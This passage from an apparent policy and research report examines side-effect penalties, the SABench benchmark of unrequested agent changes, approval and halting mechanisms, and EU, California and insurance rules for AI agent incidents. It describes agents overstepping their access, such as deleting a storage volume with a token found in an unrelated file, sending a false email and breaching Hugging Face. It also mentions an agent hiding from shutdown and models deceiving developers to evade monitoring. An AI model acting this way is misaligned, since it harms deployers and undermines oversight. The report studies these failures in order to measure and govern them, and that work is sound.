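| Answering questions about bookings | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keeping the website running | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The mean change is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 3, and the deletion is worth 2 − 3 = −1. Doing nothing is worth 0 if it earns no task reward, so the agent does not delete the volume.

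With the same numbers, the agent makes a different decision under the 2019 formula, which divides the total change by the total value of the goals after doing nothing. That is 12/18, or about 0.67. With λ = 0.5 the penalty is only 0.33, so the agent deletes the volume for a net reward of 1.67. The weight would have to exceed 3 to prevent this, so a penalty weight can't be interpreted without knowing which formula it is used in.

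The vertical bars in the formula mean that increases count as well as decreases. Becoming more capable is not obviously a side effect, but Turner and colleagues illustrate why it should count with an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. If the agent hides, it can pursue all its auxiliary goals better than if it were off, so the penalty must count increases to discourage hiding.

The designers can use random goals instead of choosing sensible ones, such as answering questions about bookings. In the 2019 experiments, on small grids, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent most side effects. The idea is that destroying something makes many goals harder to achieve, including ones that nobody wrote down.

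The 2020 experiments used a single auxiliary goal and a much larger game, SafeLife, in which patterns of cells grow and die. In one task, the penalised agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In another, it caused about three-quarters as many side effects as the ordinary agent, and in a third it caused 63% as many but earned less reward. When the researchers set λ too high, the agent stopped moving.

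The agent's penalty in SafeLife used the stepwise baseline, but the researchers measured side effects by comparing the final pattern of cells with how it would have looked without the agent. The agent never received this score, so it had no incentive to offset its effects. For this reason, a baseline that would be harmful in training can still be suitable for an evaluation.

### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

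These penalties require an estimate of what the agent could still achieve after each possible action. Researchers can train a network to estimate this in a game, but it is much harder to estimate for an agent with access to a company's email. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces these estimates with more general scoring functions. Its method also adjusts λ while the agent is running, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

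Current evaluations of language-model agents mostly take the simpler approach of specifying what the agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of changes that the user's request authorises. The grader counts any other change the agent makes as "collateral damage", except for minor bookkeeping such as marking a message as read after replying to it.

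In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. The company also has an open support ticket about the same fault. Four of the 11 models tested achieved the goal by replying to the client, but then caused collateral damage in the same run by commenting on the ticket, which nobody had asked them to do.

SABench ignores reads and failed calls, as τ-bench does. It needs no baseline, because the grader counts only changes made by the agent's own successful calls and excludes those made by colleagues. Its disadvantage is that it doesn't measure consequences. An unnecessary comment on a ticket and an email to the wrong client each count as one unauthorised change, although the grader labels changes that people outside the company can see.

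Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and it could differ greatly between models that completed similar numbers of tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

The paper also reports that 12.8% of successful runs caused collateral damage, but 192 of those 252 runs were on tasks where every run counts as successful. In these 45 tasks, the request is ambiguous, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two. The agent should ask which one is meant, so SABench authorises no changes and sets no goal that a run could fail to meet. In the tasks with a goal, 4.1% of successful runs caused collateral damage.

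People do not always agree on what a request authorises. Three volunteers judged 106 possible changes without knowing how SABench had classified them. There was a clear majority on 78 of the changes, and it agreed with SABench on 72 of those. The overall rate also depends on how strict the rule is, falling from 15.2% to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the company count.

Some side effects do not appear as changes to anything the agent touched. When an agent in NFTBench gives Bob the token without first emptying the attached account, Bob gains control of the 50 dollars in it. The money stays in the same account, so a list of transfers would not show the problem. Attainable utility preservation is better suited to this case, at least in principle, because it concerns what somebody can still do rather than what has moved. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse on feasible tasks with attached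 accounts than on those involving rentals and locks.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested whether instructions could reduce unauthorised changes. On 115 of the riskier tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the company or changing anything the user had not named. GPT-5.4's rate of collateral damage fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share of runs in which it achieved the goal fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Part of that loss may be because nobody in the test answers the agent's questions. A real user could have approved the change and let the agent finish.

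## Which actions must be recorded, approved or reported?

Telling GPT-5.4 to stop and ask reduced its unrequested changes but also made it finish fewer tasks, so whoever supervises an agent has to choose which actions justify an interruption. A supervisor works during the run and needs events small enough to record, check or stop one at a time, whereas a benchmark's grader can examine the run after it ends. The tool call is the usual choice because the harness already handles each call separately and can hold it back.

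An AI agent usually makes too many tool calls for a person to approve them all, so the most useful place for a check is often just before an effect becomes irreversible. Suppose an agent makes 400 calls in a day, and four of them have effects that can't be undone. At 15 seconds per approval, checking every call takes 100 minutes, while checking those four takes one minute. A person who has to check all 400 is also likely to stop reading them, the way some pharmacists click through warnings out of habit.

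The last point at which someone can prevent a loss depends partly on other companies' systems. At PocketOS, that point came before the harness sent the delete command. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours, so someone would have two days to cancel the same command.

A check at the last moment gives the reviewer little to go on, however. A request to delete a storage volume looks routine by itself. This one was alarming because the agent was working on a test environment and had taken the token from an unrelated file. Records therefore have to start well before the step that needs a person's approval. Some harms also happen too early for such a check to prevent. If an agent opens a medical file and the harness sends the contents to the developer's servers, blocking the agent's next command does not undo the disclosure.

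### How agent products ask for approval

Coding agents often have different approval rules for reading and writing. In its standard permission settings, Anthropic's Claude Code reads files without asking, but asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. The user can approve a command once or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that type. OpenAI's Codex bases its rules more on where the action takes place. A user can let it edit files and run commands freely in one folder, but require it to ask before it changes anything elsewhere or uses the internet.

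Agents that operate a web browser tend to ask for approval based on an action's consequences. OpenAI designed Operator to seek confirmation before significant steps such as placing an order or sending an email, and Perplexity's Comet needs the user's authorisation for each purchase. A rule based on clicking could not separate opening a product page from buying the product, because both are done with a click.

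In the deletion case, all three approaches could stop the delete command, but for different reasons. Claude Code would ask for approval because the agent was about to run a command, and Codex because the command needed internet access. A rule based on consequences would require approval because the command would destroy data, provided the software recognised what the command did. None of the three would normally require approval before the agent opened a file in its own project and found the token.

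An approval can also cover more than the user had in mind. Suppose an agent keeps checking whether a site is online, so the user lets it send web requests without asking. The user approved this type of command after seeing one harmless example, but the same permission may cover a web request that deletes a storage volume.

### Read-only and destructive labels

To ask about the right calls, a harness needs to know what each tool does. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools, lets a tool's supplier attach four labels:

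| Label | Meaning if true | Default if the supplier leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things; if false, it only adds | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. A harness could let read-only tools run without approval and ask a person before running a destructive one. But under the protocol, the labels are only hints, and applications should not base decisions on labels from suppliers they do not trust.

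Even accurate labels miss some harm. A tool that fetches web pages is read-only because it changes nothing. But a web request sends the site's owner information, so if the agent puts a customer's phone number in the web address, the owner receives the number. The open-world label gives some warning of this, but it also applies to every harmless search.

"Destructive" also differs from "irreversible". An email tool adds a message to an inbox and deletes nothing, so its supplier can truthfully label it non-destructive, but nobody can reliably take back the false email at step 8 of the deletion case. A tool that moves files to a recycle bin might carry the destructive label, although the user can restore them with one click.

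The labels apply to a whole tool rather than to each call. A tool that can run any command must be labelled destructive, because some commands delete things. A harness that relied on the label alone would require approval both when the agent lists files in a folder and when it erases a database.

A series of calls can also cause harm when each call is harmless on its own. Suppose a company's payment tool requires approval above $500, and an agent pays 20 invoices of $450 each to a supplier that has billed the company twice. The agent spends $9,000 without approval. A daily limit would catch this, but only because payments are easy to add together. If an agent reads 40,000 customer records one at a time, each call may look like ordinary support work, but together the calls copy the whole customer list. The check then has to cover the whole series of calls, which no single label describes.

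### Stopping an agent that is already running

A supervisor who has not approved each call in advance can still try to stop the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If an agent completes one call every two seconds, it would finish 17 calls in that time, and 100 such agents working in parallel would finish 1,700.

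The 35 seconds is the company's maximum for its own jobs, not for every product built on its models. It is counted from the halt order, so it excludes the time someone takes to notice the problem. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds would, at that rate, have deleted more than 16,000 in 35 seconds.

Stopping the model's output does not necessarily stop what the model has already started. If the agent has asked a storage service to delete a volume at midnight, the service will delete it even if the model is no longer running. Somebody would have to cancel the request at the service to prevent the loss. A fast stop helps most with harm that builds up over many calls, while a delay like Railway's helps with a single disastrous call.

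### Logs and human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires records and human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include safety components in critical infrastructure and software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. An agent that repairs car-rental software is not on that list. The same model and harness could become part of a high-risk system if a company sold them to sort job applications.

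The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these are events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article doesn't mention tool calls, so a provider has to work out which ones are relevant.

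Suppose a recruitment agent opens an applicant's social media page, reads that she is pregnant, and rejects her application. No one could tell from a log of the rejection alone whether the page had influenced it. To identify the risk of discrimination, the provider would need to record what the agent read as well as what it decided.

The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

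The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming a less reliable record of how they reach their results. This limits its use to developers as a record of why a model acted. A log of calls, credentials and returned data is better evidence of what an agent did, though it may not show why.

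Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. For most other systems, the power to reverse an output may be enough. A recruiter can take a job application back out of the rejected pile, for example, but reversal works badly if an agent has already told the applicant or deleted the application.

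### The dates now in force

Articles 12 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a week before that date. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

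A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Replacing the model inside an agent could well be such a change, so the exemption may not last long for systems whose developers update them every few months.

The start date of the duty to report serious incidents is less clear. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended start dates, shows that the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. The reporting duty is in Article 73, outside that chapter, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 should apply to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left this date unchanged. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028 for incident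 reports as well.

Both answers have some basis. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A provider can therefore argue that the duty exists but no system yet falls under it.

### Harm that would not have happened without the system

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

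- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law duties meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* treats an incident or malfunction as a cause "if, without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", even if a person's decision comes in between. Its examples include a doctor choosing the wrong treatment after a system misreads a medical image, and a lender refusing a loan after a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable. A court deciding who pays might ask whether the doctor's carelessness broke the chain of causation, but the provider would have to report the incident either way.

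Often nobody can be certain what would have happened otherwise, so the draft also accepts a probable causal link. Suppose a system wrongly classifies patients with a certain illness as low risk, and 80% of those it misses die, compared with 30% of those treated promptly. If prompt treatment never makes things worse, it would have saved 50 of every 80 patients who died, or 62.5%. The error was therefore probably a cause of any one of those deaths. If prompt treatment reduced the death rate only to 50%, it would have saved 30 of every 80, or 37.5%, and the error would probably not have been a cause.

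Even then, the provider might have to report the death. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a death as soon as it *suspects* a causal relationship, and a 37.5% chance seems enough for suspicion.

The draft limits the test to a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes incidents due to users' unexpected errors. A doctor who reads "high risk" on the screen and types "low risk" into the patient's notes has made an error of their own. Trusting a wrong "low risk" result is different, because a hospital buys such a system so that doctors will rely on it. Cases are difficult when the instructions require doctors to check every scan and many don't. A provider that knows this happens will struggle to call the omission unexpected.

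A provider normally has at most 15 days from learning of a serious incident to report it to the national authority. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests across several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first. A deployer must tell the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

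The two-day limit applies only if the disruption is irreversible, which may be unclear at first. At PocketOS, for example, data that seemed lost turned out to be recoverable. Under the European Commission's draft, the loss of essential records, such as patient data, counts as irreversible if nobody can reliably restore them. Suppose an agent built into a hospital's control systems erases patient records, and the cloud provider needs a week to find out whether another copy exists. Under the draft, the provider of the agent should send an initial report without waiting for the answer.

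Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples of such alterations. After a bad deletion, a developer may want to change the agent's instructions and try the task again, but would have to notify the authorities first if the change could obscure the cause.

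The "without it" test is not yet settled because the guidance is not final. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It then planned to develop guidance on incidents during 2026. In August 2026, Latvijas Banka still listed the document as a draft.

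### Advanced models and the Hugging Face intrusion

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. This separate duty comes from Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the power to enforce it starts on 2 August 2026.

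One of the July 2026 intrusions shows how the reporting duty works when an event starts inside the developer's own company. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI, which had been running an internal evaluation, revealed that agents built on two of its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also informed the AI Office.

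*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The second conclusion is plausible because Article 3(49) lists harms and not intrusions. If an agent entered a company's servers, read a few technical files and left, the event might be an important warning without causing serious harm to anyone's property, health or rights.

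The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wants information about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Its question about the number of incidents suggests that the companies' reports had not given it a complete count.

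### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The definition covers four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
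- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The law includes only certain kinds of event, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

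| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most advanced models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Provider of the model | Developer of the model |
| What must happen | A listed harm | A listed harm | A listed harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

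California sets a much higher threshold for harm. If an agent's mistake ruined $10 million of factory equipment and hurt nobody, it could be a serious incident in the EU but would not be a critical safety incident in California. The theft of a model's weights would also not qualify in California until somebody was injured. But California's fourth category, which has no equivalent in the EU's definition, requires no harm, so a developer may have to report a model's conduct that had no effect outside the company.

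Unlike the US crash-reporting order for cars, neither law covers every event that happens shortly after an AI system was active. A provider that sincerely believes its system did not cause the harm may therefore conclude that it has nothing to report. Covering every event within a fixed period would avoid this, but the length of that period would be hard to choose for agents. A car's part in a crash is usually over within seconds, whereas an agent can schedule a deletion in March that nobody notices until an auditor asks for the records in June.

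## Where do these boundaries conflict, and what falls between them?

A deletion that nobody notices for three months may never reach a regulator, but the company that deployed the agent will still have to deal with its customers, insurers and perhaps a court. They would all look at the same eight steps of the deletion case but count different ones as part of the agent's action.

In the table below, a step is inside a rule if it belongs to the conduct, event or loss that the rule deals with. It is disputed if both sides would have a reasonable argument. The agent runs on the deployer's own computers. The table uses the EU's directive for product liability and W.R. Berkley's absolute wording for the AI exclusion. The cyber policy pays only after unauthorised access, and the evaluation compares final states. For incident reports, the table uses the EU's Article 73, assuming the agent is part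 of a high-risk system.

| Rule | 1. Task set | 2. File read, token found | 3. Reasoning | 4. Command written | 5. Command sent | 6. Data erased | 7. Bookings lost | 8. False email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-access law (US) | Disputed | Outside | Outside | Outside | Disputed | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Defamation | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
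| Product liability | Outside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| AI exclusion | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Cyber cover | Outside | Disputed | Outside | Outside | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Outside |
| Safety engineering | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside | Disputed | Outside | Disputed |
| Evaluations | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside | Outside | Disputed |
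| Incident reporting | Outside | Disputed | Disputed | Inside | Inside | Disputed | Outside | Outside |

The eight rules split evenly on whether the delete command at step 4 counts. Only the AI exclusion clearly includes the lost bookings at step 7, and it takes insurance cover away. Customers would normally sue over the lost bookings in contract or negligence, where the result depends on what the company promised or should have foreseen.

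Under product liability law, a court could look for a defect in anything the agent did from reading the file to sending the command. But the directive does not compensate businesses for erased data, or anyone whose only harm is lost bookings or a damaged reputation.

### Why some cells are disputed

Most of the disputes over access and cyber cover depend on whether the agent was authorised to use the token. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access if they obtain information from a part of a computer that is off limits to them, but not if they misuse information they were allowed to see. Ropes & Gray conclude that the CFAA protects data best when the data is behind a clear technical barrier, such as a login. The provider's barrier accepted the token for every kind of operation, so a judge could find the access authorised even though the company had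 created the token for something else.

The same login could be authorised under the statute and unauthorised under the cyber policy without a judge misreading either one. The rule of lenity narrows "without authorisation" in the statute, while the rule that ambiguity counts against the insurer broadens "unauthorised access" when it is the trigger for cover.

Step 1 is disputed under the CFAA because the access must also be intentional, and the person who set the task never mentioned the provider. The statute's damage provisions require either an intention to cause damage or intentional access without authorisation, so the erasure does not make the claim much easier.

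Step 2 is disputed under cyber cover because some policies, such as Arch's, count access to a password as a breach in itself. The insurer may owe something for the erasure and the lost bookings if the breach happened at step 2 or step 5, but it owes nothing for either if there was no breach.

In safety engineering, the system's boundary depends on who does the analysis. The provider's engineers can add a delay to deletions, so they would include the erasure. The deployer's engineers cannot change the provider's software and might treat it as part of the environment. They would analyse the email only if they had listed misleading a customer among the losses to avoid. An evaluation has a similar difficulty at step 8, because it catches the email only if the final state it compares includes the outbox.

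The reporting duty requires an incident or malfunction that leads to a listed harm. Reading the file passes the European Commission's draft test, because the agent would not have had the token otherwise. But reading a file in the agent's own project is harder to call a malfunction, and so is the reasoning that followed. Whether the erasure counts as a listed harm is disputed, because it is unclear if "serious harm to property" includes harm to a car-rental firm's electronic records.

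### Who pays the $700,000?

Suppose the deletion case costs the company that deployed the agent $700,000. The company spends $120,000 restoring data and loses $200,000 of income. Its customers successfully claim $300,000 for their lost bookings, and the cloud provider successfully claims $80,000 for the false statement in the email.

The company has three policies with limits high enough for the whole loss, and deductibles and waiting periods don't matter. The general liability policy uses ISO's standard form, in a state whose courts read "arising out of" broadly. The professional policy covers claims over mistakes in the company's services to customers, but not defamation. The cyber policy covers the company's own losses and its customers' claims, but only if they result from unauthorised access.

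| Part of the loss | General liability | General liability with CG 40 47 | Professional | Professional with absolute AI exclusion | Cyber, if token use was authorised | Cyber, if it was unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring data, $120,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Lost income, $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Customers' claims, $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
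| False statement, $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $80,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $620,000 |

The general liability insurer owes nothing for the data or the lost income because it pays for claims by outsiders, not for the company's own losses. The customers are outsiders, but their loss was financial. Arguing that they lost the use of a car probably would not help them either, even though the standard form counts loss of use of tangible property as property damage. PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015) explains that the standard form does not treat electronic data as tangible property and also excludes damages arising out of the loss of data or the inability to access it.

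The general liability policy covers only the false statement. The standard form excludes statements that the insured knows are false, and the insurer might produce model reasoning that identifies the model's own command as the cause of the data loss. But the insured is the company, and nobody there knew the statement was false. But CG 40 47 removes this cover, even in a state that requires a direct causal link, because the model itself wrote the defamatory sentence. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, would have the same effect.

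CG 40 47 therefore costs the company $80,000, or about 11% of the loss, because the standard form never covered the rest. The absolute exclusion in the professional policy costs it $300,000. Across all three policies, the company would receive:

| | Token use authorised | Token use unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Neither AI exclusion | $380,000 | $700,000 |
| Both AI exclusions | $0 | $620,000 |

The professional and cyber policies may both cover the customers' claims, but the company can recover that $300,000 only once. The two exclusions together cost it $380,000 if the token use was authorised, but only $80,000 if it was not, because the cyber policy then covers the customers' claims. Fenwick warns that exclusions can "stack" across policies until none covers an event. This happens to the company that receives nothing, even though each insurer has applied its own wording correctly.

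### What real cyber policies change

Real cyber policies can produce almost the reverse of these results. PLF's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement*, a 2026 wording for Oregon lawyers, pays for lost income and data recovery only after a security breach. It covers restoring data only if the data was on computers that the policyholder operates and either owns or leases. If the cloud provider operated the storage, the company could not recover the $120,000 even if using the token was a breach.

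But for claims by outsiders, the same endorsement also counts computers that a hosting company runs for the policyholder. Its definition of a data breach includes the "loss" of personal information in the policyholder's care, even without an intruder. If the lost bookings contained customers' names and addresses, the company could argue that the insurer owes the $300,000 even if the token use was authorised.

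Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* covers lost income after either a system failure or a security breach, but covers data recovery only after a security breach. The income cover extends to an "unintentional and unplanned interruption" of a supplier's computers. The company could argue that it did not plan to lose the use of its storage. The insurer could answer that the provider's computers ran normally throughout and carried out a valid request.

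A company could also buy separate cover for the customers' claims. PropertyCasualty360 explains that ISO sells a form for liability over lost electronic data, CG 00 65, because the standard form excludes it. An insurer could add an AI exclusion to that form too. Fenwick suggests that companies consider a captive, an insurer the company owns, to pay when an exclusion removes other cover. A captive can pay promptly and on wording the company chooses, but unless it buys reinsurance, the $700,000 still comes from the company's own money.

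These sums are also based on a loss at only one company. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters, in the report carried by Claims Journal, that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations. An executive at the broker Aon, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. If a faulty model update made thousands of agents delete data on the same day, such an exclusion could remove the $620,000 no matter how the company had resolved the argument about its token.

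### The user's act and the AI's loss

The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant as a tool and attributed its access to the shopper. ISO's exclusion refers only to the technology, so it applies no matter who used it. In the deletion case, a court could therefore find that the company itself accessed the provider's computers, while the company's insurer could say the loss "arose out of" AI.

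California's *AB 316* bars the company from arguing in its defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Berkley's exclusion defines AI in much the same way. The company's insurer can refuse to pay because of the agent, even though the company cannot blame the agent when its customers sue.

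*AB 316* and the exclusion are compatible because *AB 316* concerns what the company owes its customers, while the exclusion concerns who reimburses the company. But if the company cannot afford $300,000 and has no insurance for it, the customers may recover little even though the company remains liable.

An employment case has produced a different answer about whose act it is. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a discrimination case against Workday, a maker of personnel software. The court allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool had functioned as an agent of the employers who used it, so Workday itself could be liable. The maker of software that works on a customer's instructions can thus face a claim by a job applicant, although Perplexity's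 software did not make Perplexity a visitor to Amazon.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the Ninth Circuit was interpreting a criminal statute about entering computers and, as ZwillGen notes, did not decide whether a developer might be responsible on other grounds.

The company in the deletion case also has a reason to describe the same act differently to its insurer and to the provider. To collect $620,000 from its cyber insurer, it must argue that the agent used the token without authorisation. The provider could repeat that argument in a lawsuit under the CFAA, where it must prove lack of authorisation. The company could still answer that nobody intended the access, but it would have given up the defence that the access was authorised.

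### Why the date matters

An evaluation usually ends when the agent reports that it has finished. If the agent has scheduled a deletion for midnight, comparing the databases at 6 p.m. will show nothing missing. Customers can still sue for what they lose the next morning, and they often have years to do so.

The PLF and Beazley wordings cover the company's own losses if it first discovers the breach or failure during the policy period, and lawsuits if the claim is first made during that period. Suppose an agent erases the bookings on 30 December, while the office is closed. On 1 January the company's cyber policy renews with a new AI exclusion, and on 2 January an employee finds the data gone. Because the discovery falls under the renewed policy, the company may recover nothing. If someone had checked the database on 31 December, the old policy might have covered the company's own losses.

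A test that stops too early can therefore cost a company money even if its result was accurate for what it measured. A developer could catch the midnight deletion by moving the simulated clock forward a month and comparing the databases again. No extension of the test would catch everything, because the simulation doesn't include a customer's decision to sue.

### What the agent read

Engineers count sensing as part of a safety function because a correct response to a wrong reading can still be dangerous. But final-state tests mostly do not check what a system read, and advice about record-keeping can omit this too. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) advises companies to preserve logs of an autonomous system's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. Its list does not expressly include what the system read.

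In the deletion case, the provider's log records a valid token, and the harness's log records a delete command. Neither records that the agent took the token from an unrelated file, which is the company's best evidence that the use was unauthorised. With both AI exclusions in force, $620,000 depends on whether the use was authorised.

If a company records everything an agent reads, an agent that handles 40,000 customer records would leave a second copy of them in its log, which a thief could steal. The company can reduce this risk by recording only each file's name, the time and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do. Anyone who still has the file can then check whether it is the one the agent read. This works for the token file if the company keeps it, but not for a web page that its owner has since rewritten.

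### Shared event records

A shared record would let a court, an insurer and a regulator work from one account of a run. For the deletion case, it would need at least:

- the instruction, and who gave it
- each file or page the agent read, and when
- each credential it used, to whom the company had issued it and for what purpose
- each command, and whether a person approved it
- the provider's reply, and any messages the agent sent

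With such a record, an insurer could not suggest that an employee had deleted the data, and the provider could show that its system had received a well-formed request. The record would also help an evaluator write a test based on a real failure.

The record would not settle where the act ended or whose act it was. Crane and Railway agreed on nearly every event at PocketOS but still blamed different failures. In the deletion case, even if everyone could read in the record that the company had issued the token for managing web domains, the company and its insurer would still disagree about whether using it for something else was "unauthorised".

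Companies may also hesitate to share records that could help the other side, although this does not make the records a bad idea. A log that proves to the cyber insurer that access was unauthorised also proves to the general liability insurer that generative AI wrote the email. By sharing it, a company with CG 40 47 on its policy would give up $80,000 of cover that it might have kept if the insurer could not prove its case.

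### Agent identifiers

Another proposal is for agents to identify themselves. Amazon wanted Perplexity's Assistant to do this through its user-agent string, and Perplexity declined. A fuller identifier could also name the deployer and the person or organisation the agent was acting for.

An identifier could have prevented the loss in the deletion case. If the command at step 5 had been marked as coming from an agent, the provider could have delayed the deletion or asked a person to confirm it. A provider could also tie each token to one identifier and reject the token when a different agent presents it. It would then be much easier to decide whether an action was authorised, because the technical barrier would match what the company had meant to allow.

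The main objection is that an identifier also lets a website block agents. PYMNTS reports Frankfurt Kurnit's concern that such a veto could restrict consumers' choices while protecting a platform's advertising revenue. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion, made a similar point about the injunction against Perplexity, saying it "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost). A cloud provider, by contrast, has little reason to turn away its own customer's agent but good reason to slow down the agent's deletions.

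An identifier that an agent writes for itself is also easy to falsify, since any program can send Chrome's user-agent string. A digital signature would be harder to forge, but even a genuine one identifies only the software and its account holder. The provider could use it to establish which company's agent sent the command, not whether that company should bear the loss.

### Common definitions

Legislatures and insurers already borrow definitions from one another. According to Big "I", Verisk based ISO's definition of generative AI on definitions from government sources and the NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators. Some insurers adapted the definition of AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Insurer's *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (2025) describes one filing that adds a broad phrase about machines mimicking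 human thinking before the OECD's words and a narrow one about "derived synthetic content" after them. This makes it hard to tell whether the insurer meant all AI or only generative AI.

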